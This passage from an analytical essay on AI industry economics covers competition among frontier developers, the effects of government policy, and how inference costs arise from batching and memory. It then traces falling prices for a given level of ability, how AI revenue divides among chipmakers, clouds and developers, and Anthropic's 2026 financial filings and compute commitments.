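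Low's argument is most convincing about control, because a leader with powerful investors and suppliers cannot act as it likes. But these groups do not necessarily want several leading developers. A cloud company that has invested in the most advanced developer may be happy to see it win, and software companies could all build on one model.

The argument is weaker if the leader keeps its best model for itself. The leader could sell an older model to pay for its chips and use the new one only for research. Customers and the companies that serve them would still have plenty to do, but they would have only the older model to do it with. Low expects competition to hold down the price of AI workers, partly because *AI 2027* puts the other developers less than a year behind. That reason assumes that close rivals survive, which is the point in question.

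A leading developer might even manage without customers for a while. If Anthropic sold nothing and its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, its remaining $131 billion would last a little over a year. It has also promised to buy far more compute than this, so its investors would have to be patient. But the economic limits that Low describes take years to have an effect, and a fast research loop might need only months.

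Low also thought that earning large sums from AI would be harder than *AI 2027* assumed. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 suggests that lack of income has held developers back less than he expected. He accepts that economic constraints would matter less once superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives.

### Governments can add rivals or remove them

Many governments do not want to depend on a foreign company that could cut them off. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Such a model can be a useful fallback without being at the frontier. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed a group of American and Chinese competitors from the American market.

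Antitrust law can stop a leader from buying its closest rivals, but it can do little for a rival that has run out of money, because blocking a takeover does not fund that rival's next training run.

Government purchasing can also hurt a strong developer. In February 2026 the American government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, and Anthropic began a legal challenge in March. The decision had nothing to do with how competitive Anthropic's models were. It gave other developers a chance to win those contracts, but a similar measure against a weaker company might have forced it to stop competing at the frontier.

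Licensing could also reduce the number of developers, because a small developer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of getting approval. The current American system instead puts the extra work mainly on the leading developers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary process for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open-weight ones.

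Export controls are a more direct threat to followers. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers have been able to rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

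Less frequent releases could greatly increase the lag. Suppose each major Moonshot model is about two months behind the closed frontier when it comes out. If Moonshot releases one every six months, its best model is about eight months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, that would rise to about 14 months. Other open-weight developers would fill some of the gap, but the Chinese ones face similar restrictions. The controls also give China a reason to support its own chipmakers and developers, so the result might be two separate groups of competitors instead of one winner.

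Merging developers into a national project would reduce the number of rivals fastest. The five developers that Epoch AI counted at the frontier of computing power are all American. If the US government combined their chips and staff in one project, perhaps because it feared that China was catching up, five competitors would become one even though none had lost in the market. China could do the same with its own developers, which would leave two national projects.

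Developers can also narrow the gaps between them by slowing down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about half the best closed models' lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Rivals will gain less than the full delay because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. If all the leading developers agreed to slow down equally, their order would stay the same, and only developers outside the agreement would catch up.

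### A leader can profit from a moving frontier

Rivals that catch up with the leader's models every few months may still never earn as much, because by then the leader is selling more valuable work. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves the open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

Suppose a company's new model earns *m* a month above its serving costs from work that no other model can do, and rivals need *L* months to match it. The company earns *m* × *L* before competition removes the premium. If *m* is $4 billion and *L* is three months, it earns $12 billion, enough to pay for a next model that costs $10 billion to develop. If rivals needed only two months, it would earn $8 billion, which is $2 billion less than the next model costs. A short lead can therefore be very profitable, but only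 if each new model can do enough valuable work that other models can't.

Recent prices and sales fit this account fairly well. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Willison notes that it cost half as much. Yet the leading Chinese companies still earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly the same during 2025, although the price of a given level of ability fell sharply. Many customers were apparently moving to better models instead of saving money on the old ones.

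The leader may find other ways to stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a technical advantage by training on live user feedback, as Cursor does. It predicts that open models will do best in automated work where a company runs the same task many times and cares most about cost.

However, most work does not need the best model. In December 2025, about 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored 0.6 or less on a test index where the best model scored above 0.7. The leading developer has to earn its premium from the remaining work, which keeps changing. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models could handle tasks of up to about eight hours as well as closed models could. It estimated that only closed models could manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that open models were about four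 months from doing the same.

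## What one query costs and how that cost is changing

A leader that can charge a premium for its newest model still has to pay for the chips that run it. In the examples so far, the cost of serving one more query, *c*, has been fixed. In practice, it can vary more than tenfold for the same model on the same chips, depending mostly on how many other people are using those chips.

### How a chip produces an answer

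A model handles a query in two stages. It first processes the prompt, which includes the question and any documents, instructions and earlier conversation. The chips can work on all of the prompt's tokens at once. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

A model performs about two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token in the cost equation that Hao and Merrill use. At that rate, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens must process 60 trillion tokens for customers before serving them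 has taken as much computing as the final training run.

But arithmetic is often not what limits the speed of writing. The chip keeps the parameters in its memory and has to read them all again for each new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the time to write one token as the larger of

*pN* / *B* and 2*Nb* / *C*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, and *B* is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second. The chip can do *C* operations per second and is serving *b* requests at once. Reading the parameters takes *pN* / *B* seconds regardless of *b*, while the arithmetic takes longer as *b* increases.

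### A worked example

A dense model with 100 billion one-byte parameters takes up 100 gigabytes. A hypothetical chip that rents for $3 an hour and reads 4.8 terabytes a second would take about 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters, which it must do for each token. A single user would therefore get about 48 tokens a second. At that speed, an hour's rent buys about 173,000 tokens, or about $17 per million.

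If 32 people use the chip at once, it can read the parameters once and apply them to all 32 requests, which engineers call batching. Each person still gets 48 tokens a second, but the cost falls to about $0.54 per million tokens.

Batching stops helping when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Suppose the chip can do 2,000 trillion operations a second, Erdil's figure for Nvidia's H100 chip with one-byte numbers under ideal conditions. It then reaches this point at about 208 users:

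| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | $17.36 |
| 32 | 48 | 1,536 | $0.54 |
| 208 | 48 | 10,000 | $0.08 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | $0.08 |

Reading a prompt is cheap even for a single user, because the chip can apply each parameter to many of the prompt's tokens at once. A 2,000-token prompt would take about 0.2 seconds at full speed and cost less than 0.02 cents. With 32 users, a 500-token answer would add about 0.03 cents, bringing the whole query to about 0.04 cents. The lower cost per token of reading is one reason developers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

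The example leaves out several costs. Chips don't reach their advertised speeds, and Erdil assumes they achieve 75 percent of their rated memory bandwidth and 70 percent of their rated arithmetic speed. Providers split large models across many chips, which spend part of their time exchanging results. Providers also pay for staff, failed requests and time when the chips are idle.

Long conversations add another cost. To avoid processing the whole text again for each new token, the chip keeps a "key-value cache" of intermediate results for every earlier token. Each user has a separate cache, so the chip has to read every user's cache even when it batches their queries. In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer, the cache takes up about 164 kilobytes per token.

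If 32 users have each built up 10,000 tokens, the chip must read 52 gigabytes of cache as well as the 100 gigabytes of parameters. The cost rises from $0.54 to about $0.83 per million tokens, assuming the chip has enough memory to hold everything. With 100,000 tokens each, the caches would be five times as large as the model. Demand for fast memory has raised its share of AI chip component costs. Epoch AI estimates that share at 63 percent in its May 2026 figures, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

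### Why busy providers have lower costs

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how much idle capacity raises the cost per token on real hardware. The tests ran three open-weight models on H100 chips at between 1 and 200 requests a second. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million tokens written at one request a second, and $0.87 at 25. Across the setups, a token cost between 17.5 and 36.3 times as much at one request a second as at full load. On older A100 chips, it cost 7 to 11.4 times as much.

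These results come from artificial prompts of a fixed length, and none of the three models is close to the frontier, but the mechanism applies to any model. Most of the public cost calculators that Patil surveyed either assume the chips are fully busy or leave users to guess how busy they will be, so a company considering running its own model could easily underestimate the bill.

A provider saves little by switching off idle chips, because they cost more to buy than to run. The one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion up front needs only about $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. Spread over ten years, the up-front cost would still be $3.8 billion a year.

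Large providers find it easier to keep their chips busy because their customers work in different time zones and some jobs can wait until night. If a provider has enough chips for its busiest hour but average demand is half that level, each token costs twice as much as it would at full load.

This advantage has a limit. For DeepSeek-V3, Erdil calculates an efficient setup of 54 H100 chips that serves 247 requests at once, generating 116 tokens a second for each. At $2 an hour per chip, this costs $1.10 per million tokens. Keeping this group of chips busy takes about 2.5 billion tokens a day, far more than most companies need for their own staff. A leading developer can fill many such groups, but adding more does not lower its cost per token. Batching therefore helps large providers compete with small ones but gives the largest developer little advantage over the second largest.

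Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Suppose a model uses only one in 16 of its experts, or blocks of parameters, for each token. A batch of 32 requests choosing experts at random would need about 87 percent of them, so the chips have to read almost all the expert parameters. The model still saves most of the arithmetic, but a provider needs many more users to spread the cost of reading the parameters.

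Faster answers also cost more. A provider can split a model across more chips so that each has less to read, but the chips then spend more time waiting for one another. Erdil finds that these delays limit the speed of large services more than memory bandwidth does.

Speculative decoding can reduce the problem. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, rejecting some by a rule that keeps its output probabilities the same as they would be without drafting. Erdil calculates that this would roughly double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token if the large model accepted 80 percent of the drafted tokens.

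### From tokens to tasks

People usually want a finished job, and the price of a token is only part of what it costs. The AI bill for a task is

price per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts.

For example, suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, while the number of tokens needed for a task rises from 20,000 to 600,000. The cost of the task triples, from $0.20 to $0.60.

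Reasoning models use more tokens because they may try several approaches, check the results and start again before they answer. Users often pay for these tokens without seeing them.

Agents use even more, because they reread the record of their earlier work at every step. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps ends with a record of 100,000 tokens, but it reads about 2.5 million tokens along the way. Providers can reduce this cost by keeping the cache between steps. A reading list in eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) gives OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol as $0.10 per million cached tokens, so the rereading would cost about 25 cents. Heavy use by agents can still strain a provider. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped covering the agent tool OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscriptions in April 2026.

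The number of attempts depends on how reliable the model is. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, if its user can recognise a good result. Someone may also have to check each attempt, and ten minutes of an engineer's time can cost more than the tokens.

### How accuracy rises with spending

Using more compute on each question often improves the answer. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a chart of the model's results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute per question raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent.

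The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much of this training. If so, much of the cost of better AI recurs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reasoning gains come largely with longer answers, but questions the 10,000 figure, because it rests on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis and training methods have probably improved a lot since then.

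The ARC-AGI puzzles give a longer record of what accuracy costs. Each version tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules that people can usually find without specialist knowledge. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, tried an early version of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 percent at $4,560 per puzzle. Using about 172 times as much compute roughly halved the errors. A person would do the same puzzle for about $5.

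ARC Prize estimated those costs from the price of a related model, because OpenAI released a different version of o3. Later models were much cheaper. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports results from August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. ARC Prize (2025) reviewed progress on the harder ARC-AGI-2 that December, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* adds the figure for GPT-5.2.

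| Date | Model | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 68% | about $1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | about 16% | $2–4 |
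| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30 |

GPT-5.2 came within about one percentage point of Poetiq's system at a sixteenth of the cost. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90 percent on both tests, at "a negligible cost per task" according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

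Spending more does not always buy a better result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of running Astra in September 2026 on the whole of ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that a player has to work out without instructions. On ARC Prize's standard software, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning turned off and scored 35.2 percent. At maximum reasoning effort it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 percent, probably because it wasted fewer moves.

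The software around the model mattered even more. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent for $40,705 with the standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own tools to preserve its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9 percent for $18,817. ARC Prize's human testers received about $18 per completed game, so $18,817 would have paid them for more than 1,000 games. By November, GPT-6.2 had a perfect score on the test, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

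### What an hour of AI work costs

Puzzles are a poor guide to the cost of ordinary work. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to compare the hourly cost of AI agents with that of software engineers. He used a METR chart showing how the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate grows with its budget. He divided the budget by the task length, measured by how long people take, to get the agent's hourly rate. An engineer cost about $120 an hour.

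At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour, and o3 cost $40. The rates rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do, to $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially at the frontier. If so, AI might be able to do a job long before it was worth paying AI to do it. He noted that the OpenAI figures used estimated prices and might be several times too high.

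The method probably overstates costs for another reason. The budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any task. Suppose an agent completes two-hour tasks for $2 each but needs $20 for each of the few eight-hour tasks it can do. Raising the limit from $2 to $20 lets it complete those longer tasks, which raises the measured task length slightly above two hours. Dividing $20 by about two hours gives roughly $10 an hour, even though the two-hour tasks still cost $1 an hour.

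METR's data suggest that this effect is large. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, far below the hourly rate that Ord's method gives. The tasks it completed may have been unusually easy, so this figure could be too low. Even so, the figure makes it doubtful that GPT-5 cost nearly as much as an engineer.

Large projects also suggest that AI can be much cheaper than people. In 2026, GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) puts the AI bill at about $120,000, which is about 15 cents a line. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, the same money would pay one engineer for about six months. The engineer who drove most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole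 team a year or two. The bill does not include the time of that engineer or the team that helped.

Cheap tasks can still add up to a large bill. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI presumably spends less than that, because it doesn't pay its own list prices. But the figure shows how much AI people may use when their employer sees a benefit and has the chips to run it.

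### A given ability gets cheaper quickly

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied widely between tasks.

A fall in the price per token could overstate the savings if newer models needed more tokens, so Epoch AI also compared the cost of completing whole tests. The two measures differed most for models that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of difficult science questions. For that level of performance, the price per token was falling 400-fold a year and the cost of the test 200-fold, according to Epoch AI's results as quoted by the blog Simian Words.

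In a February 2026 article, Epoch AI warns that its earlier analysis did not cover reasoning models and that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. It estimates that the cost of a given ability falls more slowly, by roughly five- to tenfold per year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

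Developers can cut the cost of a query by distilling large models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and processing each token more efficiently. Newer chips also do more calculations per dollar. Epoch AI expects limits to some of these savings, because a model may need a minimum number of parameters to be a good general agent, and distilled models seem to be less reliable outside the tests.

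OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of the month, and said that Sol nearly matched Astra at a fifth of the price. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94.2 percent, compared with 95 percent for the best GPT-6 model.

Prices within a class of product have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the token price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. These are falls of 47 and 36 percent a year, compared with at least 80 percent in Epoch AI's estimate. The most likely reason is that each class keeps improving, so a customer who buys a mid-tier model every year gets part of the gain as higher quality instead of a lower price.

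### The best available AI may not get cheaper

Someone who always buys the best model may not save anything. In May 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) compared the prices of successive models from three developers. Google's were tripling each year, and OpenAI's flagship had become more expensive again after a period of falling prices. Anthropic's had mostly stayed the same, though it had cut the price of its most powerful models. These prices are per token, so they don't include any increase in the number of tokens newer models use.

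Suppose the best model does a job for $10 this year. If the price of that quality falls to a fifth, the same work will cost $2 next year. But next year's best model might do the job better and charge $15. A customer who still buys this year's quality would then pay 80 percent less, while one who always buys the best model would pay 50 percent more, even though both buy from the same developer.

Whether the typical customer buys the cheapest capable model or the newest one depends on the work. Once several models can solve a puzzle, the cheapest is the obvious choice, because none can do better than a perfect score. In scientific research or competition with other firms, a slightly better result may be worth much more, so buyers may keep paying for the newest model.

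If prices keep falling tenfold a year, high running costs will restrict access to a new AI ability mostly in its first years. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can build a complex piece of software for $50,000 when the ability first appears. The same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

### What companies paid in 2026

List prices don't show which models companies choose. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, can see what thousands of American businesses pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), by its economist Ara Kharazian, averages prices across the models these businesses used. This effective price fell by 41 percent between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Both figures are far below the list price of frontier models' output tokens, probably because most of the tokens agents process are input, and much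 of that input is cached.

Some of the fall came from lower list prices. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and that Anthropic also announced cuts. Between the start of August and early September, the effective price of OpenAI's models fell 38 percent to 48 cents, and the effective price of Anthropic's fell 22 percent to 90 cents.

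Companies were also moving to cheaper models, and some had made one the default for their staff. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent by early September. If frontier tokens cost $2 per million and others cost $0.40, that shift would lower the average price by about 10 percent without any cut in list prices. Ramp's figure therefore measures what businesses pay for the mix of AI they choose, and the price of a given level of ability may have fallen by more or less than 41 percent.

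### Whether cheaper tokens mean smaller bills

After a 41 percent price cut, a company would have to use about 69 percent more tokens to spend the same amount. Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1 percent fall in price. With an elasticity of 2, the same price cut would nearly triple use and raise spending by 69 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, use would grow by 30 percent and spending would fall by 23 percent.

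Demand grew fast until early 2026. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president then questioned whether the spending had been worthwhile. This growth does not measure elasticity, because the models also improved a lot and many companies were using agents for the first time.

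Among the 1 percent of companies that spend the most on AI per employee, the median monthly bill fell from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Kharazian suggests that holidays may explain some of the drop, and the figures may change as more transactions come in. Token use was still growing, but he thought it might not be growing fast enough to make up for lower prices. Even at the August rate, the median company in this group would spend about $86,000 a year per employee.

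One month is too short to settle the question. Companies may take a year or more to redesign their work around cheaper AI, which would make the long-run response larger than the immediate one. Demirer and colleagues found that a 10 percent higher price reduced a host's token volume by about 10 percent. That doesn't settle the question either, because some of those customers moved to another host, so total demand for AI probably fell by less.

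### Chip rents and the growth of computing power

The cost of a token depends directly on the rent for the chip. Patil used Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour for an H100 in June 2026. At that rent, the worked example with 32 users would cost $1.26 per million tokens instead of $0.54. Patil notes that customers who reserve chips in advance, or accept that the provider may interrupt them, pay about 30 to 70 percent of the list price, or about $2.10 to $4.90 an hour.

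Erdil assumed $2 an hour for the same chip in 2025, but his figure was closer to the rate for renting many chips long-term, while $6.98 is an on-demand price. The gap therefore doesn't mean that rents tripled in a year. Older chips are cheaper. Erdil compared three generations using low long-term rates, subtracted an estimated cloud markup, and got $2.10 an hour for the H100, $1.50 for the A100 and $0.42 for the still older V100. An older chip can still be worth using if it is cheaper than a newer one by a larger factor than it is slower.

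If demand grows faster than the supply of chips, higher chip rents can cancel some of the savings from better software. In the worked example, a technique that halved the chip time per token would save nothing if rents doubled. Tangermann linked the shortage of April 2026 to delays in building data centres and expected developers to raise their prices. But by September the average price businesses paid had fallen, according to Ramp's data.

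Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Each chip can also do more useful work as models become more efficient. Suppose the price of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 1.37, the rate that Hao and Merrill assume. If prices follow costs, the number of calculations needed for the same work then falls by a factor of about 3.6 to 7.3 each year.

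On these rough assumptions, each year's new chips could do 9 to 18 times as much work of a fixed quality as the previous year's. Few existing uses of AI are likely to grow that fast for long. To use the new chips fully, developers will probably need customers to move to harder tasks that take far more tokens each, as many did when they started using agents.

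## How AI revenue divides among chipmakers, clouds, developers and users

When AI work gets cheaper to produce, customers benefit only if competition forces sellers to pass on the saving. In a chip shortage, chip owners can charge much more than the chips cost to run. Both effects appear even in a small invented market.

### Three outcomes in a small market

Suppose customers buy *Q* units of AI work a day at a price of *P* dollars a unit, and

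*P* = 10 − 0.06*Q*.

The most eager customer would pay almost $10 for a unit, but sellers have to lower the price to $4 to sell 100 units. Running the chips costs $1 per unit.

If there are only enough chips for 100 units, customers bid the price up to $4. Buyers at that price value a unit at $7 on average, so they gain $3 a unit, or $300 in total, which economists call consumer surplus. The sellers also get $3 a unit above the running cost, which is $300 of scarcity rent.

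With enough chips for 150 units and several competing sellers, the price falls to $1, consumer surplus rises to $675 and the rent disappears. A single developer that bought the same compute at cost would sell only 75 units, at $5.50 each, because selling more would require lowering the price of every unit. It would make $337.50 in profit, and consumer surplus would be about $169.

| Market | Units sold | Price | Revenue | Users' gain | Sellers' gain |
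|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage, competing developers | 100 | $4.00 | $400 | $300 | $300 |
| Plenty of chips, competing developers | 150 | $1.00 | $150 | $675 | $0 |
| Plenty of chips, one developer | 75 | $5.50 | $412.50 | $169 | $337.50 |

The $1 covers only the cost of running existing chips. If new chips cost another $2 a unit to buy, investors would stop adding them at about 117 units, where the price is $3. In the shortage, $200 of the $300 would then repay the cost of the chips, and only $100 would be true rent. High profits at one stage of the supply chain can therefore be partly a return on earlier investment.

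### Who collects the rent

Who gets the $300 in a shortage depends on who has to compete. If several developers with similar models need chips, they outbid one another until chips cost $4 a unit, and the chip owners collect all the rent. If the chip owners charge only $2, perhaps to keep customers loyal, the developers that get the chips keep $200 of the rent.

The reverse happens when many cloud companies compete for one developer. The developer wants only 75 units, so if the clouds can supply 100, some of their chips will be idle. Each cloud would rather accept a little over $1 than earn nothing, so the developer keeps nearly all of the $337.50.

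If every developer has to buy from one dominant chip seller, that seller can collect the $337.50 itself without a shortage, by supplying only enough chips for 75 units. Users pay $5.50 whether a shortage or the seller limits supply.

Long contracts fix part of the division of revenue before anyone knows what AI work will sell for. Suppose a developer promises to buy 100 units of computing a day from a cloud at $3 a unit, which covers the running cost. While the developer can sell each unit of AI work for $4, it earns $100 a day. If other companies then build enough chips to bring the price down to $1, the developer loses $200 a day, and the cloud still receives its $300.

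### Anthropic's profit before and after research

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 shows how one leading developer's revenue divides. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and research and development cost $9.7 billion.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Left over, as a share of revenue |
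|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 100% |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | 26% |
| Other operating costs | about $4.9 billion | −4% |

Kahn describes the whole $9.7 billion as spending on computing and infrastructure, but this seems too high. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, including the chips that serve customers, at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes researchers' pay. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the $9 billion leaves at least $6.5 billion of compute for other purposes, presumably mostly research.

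The 85 percent margin shows roughly what Anthropic gains from extra sales, since answering another query does not add to the research bill. But Anthropic could not keep that margin for long if it stopped research, because rivals tend to match a given model within months, and it would then have to cut its prices. Some of its research spending is therefore a cost of keeping existing revenue, and the rest is an investment in future models, but accounts don't separate the two.

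### The third quarter

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. The amendment added results for July to September, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, slightly more than the 45 percent in earlier reports. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, gives the compute figures, from which one can calculate the first quarter's figure by subtraction.

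| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

Compute costs rose by 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third.

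Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. The company did not disclose the price difference, but a premium of 13 percent would have been enough to account for the whole loss.

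Much of the $5.0 billion may have gone to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns large numbers of Nvidia chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX's largest customer also paid it about $5.0 billion in the quarter, a third of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic, though neither company has confirmed it. In October, SpaceX announced its first profit since its stock market listing, which *AI* (Parekh, 2026) credits to its AI business. If the reports are right, SpaceX collected some of the rent because it happened to have spare chips during a shortage.

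Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of how its business is performing. In the first nine months of 2026 its net loss was $104.0 billion, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, so they became more valuable as Anthropic's shares did. Accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss, even though it paid nothing. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the same nine months.

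Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives its staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. The adjusted margin overstates the company's profitability for its owners, because giving shares to employees reduces the other owners' stakes. On either measure, more expensive compute in the third quarter reduced the share of revenue that Anthropic kept.

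### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Journalists reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from less than $300 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they counted different things.

Anthropic's firmest spending commitments are its minimum payments to three clouds. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the clouds deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but after the first months of 2027 either company can end them with 90 days' notice.

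Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) includes $125–150 billion for capacity that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its own table of contractual commitments because the amount depends on how much its suppliers deliver. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers a further amendment on 10 November, which gives the most recent total.

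| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $441 billion | The 70 percent of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| $542–567 billion | Cloud capacity, with the estimate for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | All seven large contracts | Tully |
| $750 billion | Clouds, chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Parekh |
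| $895 billion | All purchases and leases, as of 2 November | Rijo |
| $901 billion | The same, as of 10 November | EconoTimes |

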